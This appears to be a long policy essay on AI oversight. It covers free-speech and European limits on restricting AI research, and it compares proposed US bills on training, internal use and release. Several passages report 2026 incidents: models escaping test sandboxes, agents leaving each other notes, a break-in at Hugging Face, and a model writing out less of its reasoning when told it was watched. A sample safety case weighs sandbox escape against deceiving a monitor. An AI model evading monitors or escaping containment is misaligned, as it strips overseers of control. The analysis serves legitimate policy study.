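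The argument that regulation burdens research remains strongest for open research. If the law made developers responsible for preventing misuse of weights they had published, or for switching the model off, few could publish without legal risk. A duty to report what happened during training would not have this effect.

### Losing the race

Mint reports that President Trump has rejected a global slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins the race for AI, wins". This argument counts against an oversight rule only if the rule would appreciably slow a country's developers, rivals would not slow down too, and losing the lead would be worse than the harm the rule would prevent.

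The first assumption is false for most disclosure rules. A leading company will not lose its lead by doing a thousand hours of paperwork, though it might by pausing for several months.

The second is only partly true. Casper and colleagues reported that in February 2025 China and the EU, among others, already required developers to register models, while the United States had only proposed it. Enforcement may be lax, but an American register would give China little advantage. Mint also reports that AI researchers in China have raised concerns about the speed of progress.

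The objection to a pause is serious until a country can check that its rivals have stopped too. Fortune (2026) reported in July on a letter that called for international work on tools to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at once. Some experts suggest a deal similar to nuclear arms control.

Amodei's proposal for a legal speed limit on AI that builds its successors falls in between. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) says Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the limit to itself. This suggests that one leading company thinks it can withstand a short delay, but it is weak evidence of whether a country could withstand a long one.

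Concern about the race is a reason for more oversight of security. If a technical lead is so valuable, a rival gains a great deal by stealing the weights of an unreleased model, so anyone who wants their country to win should want developers to protect those weights from the moment they exist.

### Rules that go out of date

Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* explains that critics of compute thresholds consider 10^26 operations an arbitrary limit on the next generation of models. As that threshold becomes a worse guide to ability, a law that took years to pass may apply to the wrong companies for years.

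How much this matters depends on what the threshold triggers. Casper and colleagues accept that compute is a poor guide to risk, but think it may be the only workable one until governments can evaluate models well. Wrongly catching a company means some needless paperwork if the only duty is to register, but could end a useful project if the threshold triggers a ban. A threshold can also miss a dangerous model, in which case even a light rule doesn't help.

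A badly drafted AI law can cause problems even before the technology does. In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Howard (2024) criticised SB 1047 for regulating models instead of the systems built from them. He later learned that the original definition was meant to refer to systems but contained an error.

Arguments against regulation also go out of date. In 2023 Howard thought limits on training computation would be impossible to enforce, partly because volunteers could pool their gaming computers to train large models. But in 2026, frontier models still came from a few companies with enormous data centres.

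Lawmakers can avoid some of the problem by writing rules about events, such as a duty to tell the victim when a model breaks into a computer, which will make sense whatever the model's design. They can also attach rules to companies, or let an agency update the definitions, as New York's new office may be able to do. But the discretion an agency needs to keep a rule current also lets it make the rule too strict. Ng thinks governments unsure of their technical judgement should hold back, because no regulation is often better than too much.

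### How far each argument reaches

The claim that a model does no harm until someone uses it is the only argument here that would rule out all oversight of development, and it fails because developers use their models long before release. The other arguments are about the costs and mistakes of regulation, so they are stronger against strict rules than against light ones.

The arguments for leaving research alone are weak objections to requiring large developers to register the models they use internally, report break-ins or protect unreleased weights. They are much stronger objections to a pause or a licence for each training run. Such rules would impose a large and certain cost to prevent a harm that nobody can yet estimate well, and without an international agreement that cost would fall on one country's developers. Audits and supervision fall in between, and the strength of the objections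 to them would depend largely on the auditors' fees and the officials' competence.

Ng himself makes a good case for disclosure. He told the Senate forum that the public learned about many of the problems with social media through whistleblowers, journalists, academics and luck, and that he wanted large AI platforms to open their records so that this would not happen again. He was thinking of products with many users, but the public found out about the 2026 break-ins in a similarly haphazard way, and some of the models involved had no users outside the company.

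## Whether governments may restrict AI research

Another objection is that a government has no business deciding what people may investigate or publish. Unlike most of the earlier objections, which concern the rules' costs and effectiveness, this one would apply even if the risks were real and the rules worked perfectly. In the United States and Europe, constitutional law also limits such restrictions, and courts can strike down rules that go too far.

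### Four acts with unequal protection

Suppose a company invents a better training method. It uses the method to train a model on 100,000 chips, and its staff use the model to write code. One of its researchers publishes a paper about the method. Later the company posts the training code and the model's weights online.

A government might want to restrict any of these four acts. US law treats them differently because the First Amendment protects speech, and only some of them communicate anything. Running chips communicates nothing, and using a model to fix software inside a company communicates little, so courts would probably treat both as conduct. Courts usually uphold ordinary rules on business conduct because these need only a rational connection to a legitimate aim. A scientific paper is plainly speech. Code and weights are harder to classify, because code can explain an idea to a person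 and also operate a machine.

Free speech is therefore a weak objection to rules on training and internal use. The 2026 break-ins happened during training and internal use, and none of them began with a publication.

Some free-speech advocates would extend the protection further. FIRE's *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem* argues that developers make expressive choices when they select training data and fine-tune a model. This is a serious argument against rules on what a chatbot may tell its users, but a weak one against rules that require developers to guard their chips or seal their test sandboxes, because a company can comply with those without changing what the model writes.

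When a rule restricts speech, US courts ask whether the rule depends on what is said. A ban on all loudspeakers after 10 p.m. is content-neutral, and the government must show that it substantially serves an important interest. A ban on using loudspeakers to criticise the mayor is content-based, and the government must show that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws pass this second test, which is called strict scrutiny.

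### Stopping a publication in advance

US courts are most suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government prevents a publication instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1931 the Supreme Court said the government could do this in a few exceptional cases, such as to stop someone publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971 the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost. Two justices wrote that it would have had to prove "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

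Requiring a licence to publish is also a prior restraint. Courts accept some licensing schemes, but generally want clear criteria, quick decisions and a prompt chance to challenge a refusal before a judge.

Daniel Bernstein tested these principles in the 1990s. As a doctoral student, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code (the version that programmers write and read) filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him the program was a munition and he needed an export licence to publish it. Under later rules, posting such code online counted as export because foreigners could read it there, but printing it in a book generally did not.

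Bernstein sued, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled for him two to one. Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, wrote for the majority that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations. She held that the code was still protected even though it could also help run a computer. The dissenting judge thought most people wanted encryption code for what it did and had no interest in any ideas it contained.

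The licensing scheme failed because officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy. Once they referred an application to the president, no deadline applied, and no court could review the final decision. Fletcher also cited evidence that software companies had reason not to voice complaints about the process, since they depended on the officials they would be criticising. An AI licensing office could discourage developers from complaining in the same way.

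The case settled much less than people often suggest when they cite it as proof that code is speech. Fletcher wrote that much software is surely not expressive. She gave no opinion on object code, the version a computer runs, and did not decide whether a scheme with better safeguards would have been lawful. Less than five months later, the Ninth Circuit withdrew her opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*), but that panel never ruled. Before the rehearing, the government announced changes to its rules, and in January 2000 it exempted publicly available encryption source code, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*.

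A more recent case is less favourable to people who publish files for others to run. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in the east, considered New Jersey's restrictions on files for 3D-printing guns. The judges agreed that code can be speech but dismissed the challenge because the publisher had not shown that its files communicated ideas and were more than a tool, as The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* explains. The ruling sets out five factors for deciding when code counts as speech, according to the law journal article *Is Code Protected Speech?* The ruling does not bind courts in California, where several leading AI developers have their headquarters.

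Weights look more like the gun files than like Snuffle, because nobody reads billions of numbers to learn an idea. Still, a university group that posts a small model's weights so others can check a published finding would have a better claim to protection than a company distributing a product.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the political magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop it, and the judge agreed in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979). He thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a bomb faster.

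Warren relied on what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the article, the mistake could be corrected later, but nobody could undo a nuclear war. He also had a statute to apply, the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts data about nuclear weapon design no matter who produces the data. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because even a private citizen's idea can be secret from the moment he has it.

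Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, told MPR (1979) that the order also kept him from confirming or denying what others had published about the bomb, which made it hard to explain to the public what the case was about.

Other newspapers then printed the information, the government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November, according to First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No higher court decided whether Warren had been right. His ruling shows that a judge may stop a publication about the most destructive weapon ever built, under a statute written for such weapons. It is poor support for stopping a paper on machine learning, because Congress has passed no comparable statute for AI and the path from a training method to mass death is much less certain. If the government could suppress any paper that might help a rival move faster, it could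 suppress almost any good paper on training.

### Licences for models and secrecy for research

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) applies this law to two proposals. One would require developers to get a licence before training or releasing a dangerous model. The other would classify sensitive AI research, making it an offence to publish it without permission. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which seeks to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Both authors regard the proposals as sound policy, but they expect classification to have serious trouble in court.

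They reason that training algorithms are probably protected speech, because people write and discuss them, but that weights probably are not, because they are instructions to a machine. A court might therefore decide that requiring a licence for a model does not restrict speech. If the court decides that it does, the outcome depends on the tests the model must pass. A test of whether the model gives instructions for making biological weapons examines the content of its output, so a court could call the test content-based and apply strict scrutiny.

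Mark and Scher think a licence could survive even that. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred an organisation from training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. The justices allowed a restriction on speech because of a future harm. Classifying research would restrain publication more directly, and Mark and Scher believe the government would have to meet the much stricter standard from the Pentagon Papers case.

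Their overall conclusion is plausible, but parts of the argument are weaker than they look. They compare model weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect, but Judge Fletcher expressly left that question open. The 2026 gun-file ruling supports them better. The terrorism case is also a doubtful guide to publishing weights, because it concerned help given directly to named groups, and the Supreme Court stressed that people could still speak about those groups independently.

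Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the AI agency from public consultation and White House review, because AI changes faster than agencies can write rules. By their count, just getting permission to collect standard information from ten or more companies can take 208 days, and the steps they list add up to 268. But an agency that can change its criteria quickly without consulting anyone would be harder to defend, because it comes closer to the unchecked discretion that brought down the encryption rules. Congress could reduce this risk by making the agency publish its criteria in advance, decide by a deadline and defend refusals in court. The secret criteria that the White House used for its voluntary reviews in 2026 would be a bad model for a compulsory licence.

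A federal licence would also need an act of Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, courts require clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher find no agency with that permission for AI in general. Officials might still act under older laws, as they did when they used export controls against Fable 5, and leave the company to sue.

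Mark and Scher say less about a licence for training than about one for release, though training should be easier to regulate. Fletcher's opinion discusses building permits, which courts generally do not treat as censorship even when a newspaper needs one for a printing plant. A permit to train a large model looks similar, but a developer would need a new one for every large model, while a newspaper rarely builds a plant. A government could therefore delay the permits of a company whose chatbot it disliked. For this reason, developers would have a stronger free-speech complaint against a training licence with vague criteria than against one that depended only on security, isolation and monitoring.

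### Forcing companies to disclose

Even disclosure rules raise a legal problem, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is using this argument against AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The company also argues that the law destroys its trade secrets and is too vague.

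A lower court applied intermediate scrutiny and refused to suspend the law, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The case was before the Ninth Circuit in July 2026. A broad ruling for the company could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's similar law. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a group that filed a brief supporting California, expects the state to win. California argues that public transparency about AI is an important government interest, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

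Requiring confidential reports of break-ins would probably be legally safer than requiring public summaries. Companies in many industries already send regulators similar reports about accidents, and these reports would contain only facts about an event, with no opinion on how dangerous AI is.

### Freedom of science in Europe

European law protects research itself as well as speech about it. Under Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, scientific research "shall be free of constraint". The text does not limit this freedom to universities or to publication, so a company could argue that it covers experiments on a new model.

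The Charter's protection is broader than that in the United States but easier to limit. Article 52 allows restrictions that are provided for by law, respect the essence of the right, and are necessary and proportionate to a public interest or the rights of others. A court would ask whether a milder rule would have achieved the same aim, so isolation and reporting requirements would be easier to defend than a ban on a whole line of research. Lawmakers chose to exempt scientific research from the AI Act, and the Charter does not obviously require so wide an exemption.

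National constitutions can make research harder to restrict. Germany's Basic Law guarantees freedom of research and lists no specific grounds for restricting it, so a limit must protect another constitutional value, such as life or health. Lawmakers still have considerable discretion. In 2010 Germany's constitutional court upheld a law on genetically modified organisms that put the sites of field trials in a public register and imposed liability for contaminating neighbours' crops. The court accepted that lawmakers could act before scientists had settled the long-term risks. A register of large AI models would be fairly similar.

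The European Court of Human Rights examines prior restraints very closely, though Europe has no near-absolute rule against them. In 1991 it ruled on British injunctions that had stopped newspapers from reporting a former spy's memoirs. It accepted the injunctions for the period before the book came out in the United States, but held that keeping them in place afterward violated freedom of expression because the contents were no longer secret.

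### Whether some knowledge is too dangerous

A lawful restriction can still be wrong. Open research lets other scientists find mistakes, shares knowledge with people outside the leading companies, and helps the public judge what those companies are doing. But some knowledge may help attackers more than defenders, and nobody can take it back once it has spread. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of risk an information hazard.

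The best example in favor of secrecy is from 1940, when the physicist Leo Szilard and some colleagues withheld results that could have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. One unpublished measurement showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. Mark and Scher recount that German scientists got that measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Secrecy seems to have helped. It was also narrow and voluntary, and the scientists knew exactly what they were withholding.

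One reply is that others will soon make the same discovery. Scientists quoted in *The United States vs. The Progressive* thought that many competent researchers could work out the hydrogen bomb's basic secret from public sources. Warren answered, correctly, that delay can matter. A few months might let software companies repair flaws before attackers learn to find them. But his disparity of risk argument compared how bad each mistake would be without estimating how likely it was, and by that reasoning any imaginable catastrophe would justify any censorship.

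Another reply is that secrecy keeps the public ignorant. Warren thought people could debate nuclear policy without knowing how to build a bomb. His argument is weaker for AI, because outsiders can't judge whether a training method teaches models to cheat without knowing something about the method.

Secrecy also does not reduce the danger from whoever holds the secret. Classification would change least at the leading companies, which already keep many of their methods to themselves, and would restrict universities more, because they publish. It is not worthwhile unless a particular finding is unusually dangerous.

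### Where the legal doubt is serious

The same policy can be legally safe or doubtful depending on which act it restricts. The ratings in the table are judgements, because courts have not decided most of these questions for AI.

| Rule | Doubt in the United States | Doubt in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Security, isolation and monitoring during training, testing and internal use | Low | Low, if proportionate |
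| Registration and confidential incident reports | Low, though a broad win for SpaceXAI could raise it | Low |
| Public reports on models and risks | Moderate until the appeals court rules | Low, if trade secrets have protection |
| A licence for large training runs or internal use | Moderate; a federal licence needs an act of Congress, and any licence needs clear criteria and a right of appeal | Moderate; the government must show why lighter rules would not work |
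| A licence to publish weights | High, because courts have not settled whether weights are speech | Moderate to high, depending on the danger and who is publishing |
| Classification of privately produced research papers | Very high, except perhaps for a specific and immediate danger | High |

The major questions doctrine limits federal agencies and does not apply to state legislatures. California or New York could pass a law requiring a training licence without waiting for Congress. A federal law could override it, and the First Amendment would apply to it as it does to federal law.

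## What each form of oversight requires and which argument supports it

Congress could settle part of the legal doubt about a federal licence by passing a law. By December 2026 its members had written several frontier AI bills that differ widely in strictness. One would let officials ask for internal figures from companies that volunteer for government tests. Another would ban AI systems that match human abilities and send offenders to prison for up to 20 years. Sponsors of both bills cite the models that escaped from tests in 2026.

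The same incidents can't support both bills equally well. An argument supports a measure only if that measure would reduce the danger much more than a milder one would. Each step up from disclosure to a ban therefore needs a further reason.

### Disclosure of internal use

A disclosure rule applies when a company starts using a covered model internally. Under the proposals from Charnock, Moreno and colleagues and from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the company would describe its internal models and how it uses them, but it would still make every decision. Officials can read the reports, ask questions and, if the law allows, punish false statements.

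Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan have proposed a narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would track how well AI systems can do AI research by themselves. It could also ask developers for internal figures, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*. But Harrigan's office said participation in the government's tests would remain voluntary. A company with alarming figures could decline to take part, so officials might learn more about companies whose figures are less worrying.

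A compulsory disclosure rule can also fail if the company chooses what to report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses the definitions in California's and the EU's laws, covers the models OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around oversight. That risk does not include an employee using an internal model to plan a cyberattack. A disclosure rule therefore works better if it lists the models and risks that a report must cover.

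Incident reporting also requires a good definition of an incident. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, has a wider definition than California's law. It counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, and it also counts unauthorised access to a model's weights. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified. However, the bill does not define "loss of control", so a company could argue that it still controls any agent it can switch off.

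The case for disclosure requires only that outsiders have no other way to find out what companies do with their internal models, so it holds whether the danger turns out to be large or small. But a report does not prevent harm by itself. One of OpenAI's own teams saw warning signs in May, and the attack still happened in July.

### Audits and evaluators inside the company

An audit adds someone who can check whether the reports are true. Under the July text, a large developer would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, although the developer could pay for the work. The audit can catch a developer that violates its framework, but a developer whose framework requires very little would pass.

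The bill adds a second check for the largest companies. Private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would assess whether a company's safeguards are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test may be easier to pass than it sounds, because a company that expects its model to cure diseases can claim enormous benefits that nobody can check in advance.

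The bill gives these assessors a good reason to be strict. An assessor would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. The rule might also encourage assessors to protect themselves by listing every fault they can imagine.

It is harder to settle who should pay evaluators. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. An evaluator might still expect to lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a similar plan from OpenAI, pointed out that there are only about five frontier companies. The government might therefore assess them faster and more independently than a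 private industry that does not yet exist. The White House has nonetheless given frontier developers until 31 December to hire private auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Amodei proposed in September that every frontier AI company host embedded evaluators, a team of outsiders with continuing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

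This arrangement would suit the problem that the 2026 incidents exposed. An auditor who came once a year would probably have missed the notes that OpenAI's agents left each other in May, whereas an embedded evaluator could have seen them that week. But OpenAI's own staff did not understand the notes, so access alone would not have been enough.

The evaluators would also have no power to stop anything, and a company that invites them can ask them to leave. In his November essay, Amodei proposes making them compulsory at every frontier company.

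### Rules for the company as a whole

Several of the failures behind the Hugging Face attack, such as the missing monitoring and the wiped messages, had little to do with any one model. This is the best argument for entity-based regulation, because a company's habits affect every model it builds, including those it never releases.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act distinguishes two sizes of frontier developer. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework and pay for the yearly audit. The framework would have to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally and how it protects unreleased weights. Very large developers would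 also face the outside assessments. Officials would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and the government could impose civil or criminal penalties on companies that did not comply, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

The thresholds can exempt the companies whose internal use of AI most needs oversight. A company counts as large only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. Suppose a company spends $12 billion over three years on a model for its own research and earns $40 million. It would not count as large, so it would need neither a framework nor an audit, even though it might have one of the most capable models in the world. Anthropic's framework avoids this because either high revenue or high spending is enough.

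Officials could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds but could not lower them. If better algorithms let a company build an equally dangerous model with 10^25 operations instead of 10^26, the model would fall outside the law until Congress changed it.

### Supervision on the banking model

Bank supervisors monitor large US banks all year, read their internal documents and tell managers in confidence what to fix. They can restrict a bank's business if they think it is being run unsafely, even if it has broken no specific rule. An AI supervisor would have similar access and discretion. It could ask questions or give orders at any time, without waiting for an event such as the release of a model.

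Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, but evaluators who can only report lack a supervisor's power to enforce rules. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, comes closer to bank supervision. It would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before staff or customers used them, and it would require the models to meet federal safety standards.

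The argument for supervision is that internal systems change too quickly for periodic checks, such as annual audits, and in ways that lawmakers cannot predict.

Supervisors can fail even when they have the information. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had identified serious weaknesses before it collapsed in 2023, but the Federal Reserve's own review found that they had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Supervisors who depend on a company's cooperation may also come to see its problems the way its managers do. And their decisions are hard to challenge in court if they never have to publish their reasons.

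A government body may also have a supervisor's duties without the power to approve or block models. In June, OpenAI proposed this arrangement for CAISI, which would evaluate the most capable models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that a developer could release its model anyway if CAISI missed the deadline, so the requirement would guarantee evaluation before release only when CAISI finished on time.

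### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. Under supervision, officials have to find a problem before they act, whereas a safety case requires the developer to show that the next step is safe before taking it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to decisions about deploying a system and about developing it, which included training and fine-tuning.

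After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which the first signs of trouble had appeared. From the measures it describes, one could build a safety case for a training run like this:

1. The run will not harm anyone outside the company.
2. The agents cannot get out, because the cluster has no connection to the internet and the company's strongest models have tried to escape and failed.
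3. If an agent does get out, a monitor will alert someone on call and pause the run before it does much damage.
4. Training is unlikely to teach agents to try, because the company has removed tasks that reward cheating and penalises agents that attack the test.

Each claim needs evidence that critics can challenge. The second claim depends on how capable the models that tested the sandbox were, since a model in training may become more capable than they were. OpenAI therefore suggests also testing with model copies saved during frontier training runs, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three* (The Indian Express). The third claim depends on the monitor understanding what the agent is doing. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote out much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone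 was reading it.

The claims also depend on each other. Suppose the sandbox fails in 1 run in 100 and the monitor misses 1 escape in 10. If the two failures are unrelated, an undetected escape happens in 1 run in 1,000. But an agent clever enough to escape may also be better at deceiving the monitor. If it always deceives the monitor, an undetected escape happens in 1 run in 100.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it now reviews safety before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. An internal safety group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The company has already held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards.

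OpenAI therefore both writes the case and judges it, and competition gives it a reason to judge generously. Rodriguez points out that its 2025 safety rules allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Senator Adam Schiff also argues that profit and a collective action problem make voluntary restraint unreliable across the industry, because a company that puts safety first risks falling behind.

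Schiff's argument is a good reason to make rules compulsory for every frontier company, but not to prefer one rule over another. Compulsory audits, like compulsory safety cases, would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by skipping them. The reason to choose safety cases is that a review after a training run would come too late if the run itself could do serious damage.

A law could realistically require developers to make a safety case for containing a model, because engineers can test a sandbox. A convincing case that a very capable model has no harmful goals would be much harder to make, so requiring one before training could continue might amount to a ban.

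### Licences and pauses

Requiring a developer to wait for an official to accept its safety case amounts to requiring a licence. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require one only for release. According to Hashim and colleagues, a developer would need an assessment by an independent organisation, and then approval, before it could release an advanced model. Like any rule that applies only at release, the bill would not have stopped the 2026 break-ins.

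An emergency order is narrower than a licence, because the company may go ahead until the government intervenes. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". Anthropic's October draft would make this much harder. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model, and show a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. No other federal agency could suspend development or internal use. Baker Botts noted in November that no incident the leading companies had disclosed had caused damage near that level.

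In his November essay, about six weeks after news of the draft appeared, Amodei went further and wanted regulators to be able to block training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. He also wanted a federal law to let states be stricter, whereas his company's draft would have overridden some state laws.

An order to stop is useless if the company can't carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways of suspending or shutting down those systems.

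The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the strictest bill. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it in September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. A company that broke the law could be forced to dissolve.

The definition of superintelligent AI in Senator Sanders's bill is a serious problem. According to a summary quoted in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), the bill covers systems able to "match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks". Current models already match people on many tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, so a court might conclude that the ban applies to products that millions of people use. Most of the bill's supporters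 probably don't intend that.

A pause needs stronger premises than any other measure. Its supporters have to show that continuing would risk a catastrophe, that security rules and supervision would not prevent it, and that either developers elsewhere would stop too or stopping alone would still help. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Casar replied that laws must ban AI too powerful for humans to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). If nobody can control such systems, it hardly matters who builds them first, so the dispute is mostly about whether anyone can make them safe.

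A company can pause by itself, but outsiders may be unable to verify that it has. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for the training run it postponed. Anthropic mentioned a delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The delay is therefore likely to have been real, but the disclosure doesn't show that it made anyone safer.

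Another objection to licences is that AI is too broad for a single licensing body. An office that licensed medical software, military planning and homework help would need to understand most of the economy. This objection is strong against licensing AI in general, but much weaker against a licence that covered a few companies' largest training runs and required only that the weights be secure and the sandbox sealed.

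Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House adviser, worries that secret government testing could turn into a licensing requirement. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Ball's suggestion that a civilian agency should do the testing and keep most of it unclassified.

### What the bills reach before release

The bills' sponsors all talk about the dangers of developing AI, but the bills affect development very differently. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act since July, so the entries for it combine the July text with later reports.

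| Bill | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | No duties; CAISI may ask volunteers how they use AI in development | No duties; the same figures may cover it | Voluntary government tests would include the ability to do AI research |
| FRONTIER Act | Covers large companies once they start a big training run; the commerce secretary could suspend development in an emergency | The company's published framework must cover it | Independent assessments; the government could block dangerous models |
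| MONITOR Act | The licence does not cover it | The licence does not cover it | A licence for each advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act draft | CAISI could limit the speed of progress or the inputs to it, and require human oversight | Government evaluators test the model first | Federal safety standards; the commerce secretary could block release |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A pause until the new agency has rules; a permanent ban on superintelligence | The ban on developing superintelligence would also prevent its internal use | The agency would review other advanced models |

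The SAFE draft is the most relevant to internal use, though Hashim and colleagues describe the secretary's ordinary blocking power as applying to release. If a model failed its test before internal use, officials might need an emergency order to stop staff from using it. Emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

The revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR and SAFE bills would not override stronger state laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act came out of a larger draft that would have overridden state laws on how companies build models for three years, including laws on what companies do before deployment. States could still have regulated how people use AI.

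None of these bills has passed. The SAFE draft has one Republican sponsor, Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, and President Trump has rejected most new regulation.

### How to define self-improvement in law

Amodei wants a speed limit on AI that builds its successors. Lawmakers would have to define what the limit covers. Amodei distinguishes AI that helps people develop AI from full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor with no human involvement.

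A company could easily avoid a ban on the full version by having one employee approve the final result without understanding it, because a human would then have been involved. The monitoring bill's count of unreviewed work would similarly miss changes that staff approve but have barely read. A comprehension audit could expose this, but it would take much longer than counting approvals.

The SAFE draft leaves the details to CAISI, which could make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". These bounds would apply to the results of research rather than its methods. But capability scores depend on the tests, and a company could make slower progress on those tests than in its real work. A limit would also restrict a company whose researchers made fast progress without help from AI. CAISI could instead limit inputs such as computing power, which officials can measure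 more easily, but a company with a more efficient algorithm would make more progress with the same inputs.

CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Officials would have to decide what counts as meaningful, but they could revise their definition as research changed, which would be difficult if Congress had written it into the statute.

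Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to advance its next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. If a company trained such a model every 180 days, the rule would keep the newest model out of this research for between a third and half of the time. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would keep it out for about 8% of the time. Research would slow by less than these proportions, because staff could keep using the previous model.

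A date is easier to check than a rate of progress, but the rule still depends on two vague terms. A company could release many small updates internally, none of them "much more capable" than the last. It could also describe ordinary research as safety work. For example, a tool that finds errors in training code makes the next model both safer and quicker to build. Tech Trenches objects that under the 14-day rule, Anthropic itself decides whether such work counts as safety work or ordinary research.

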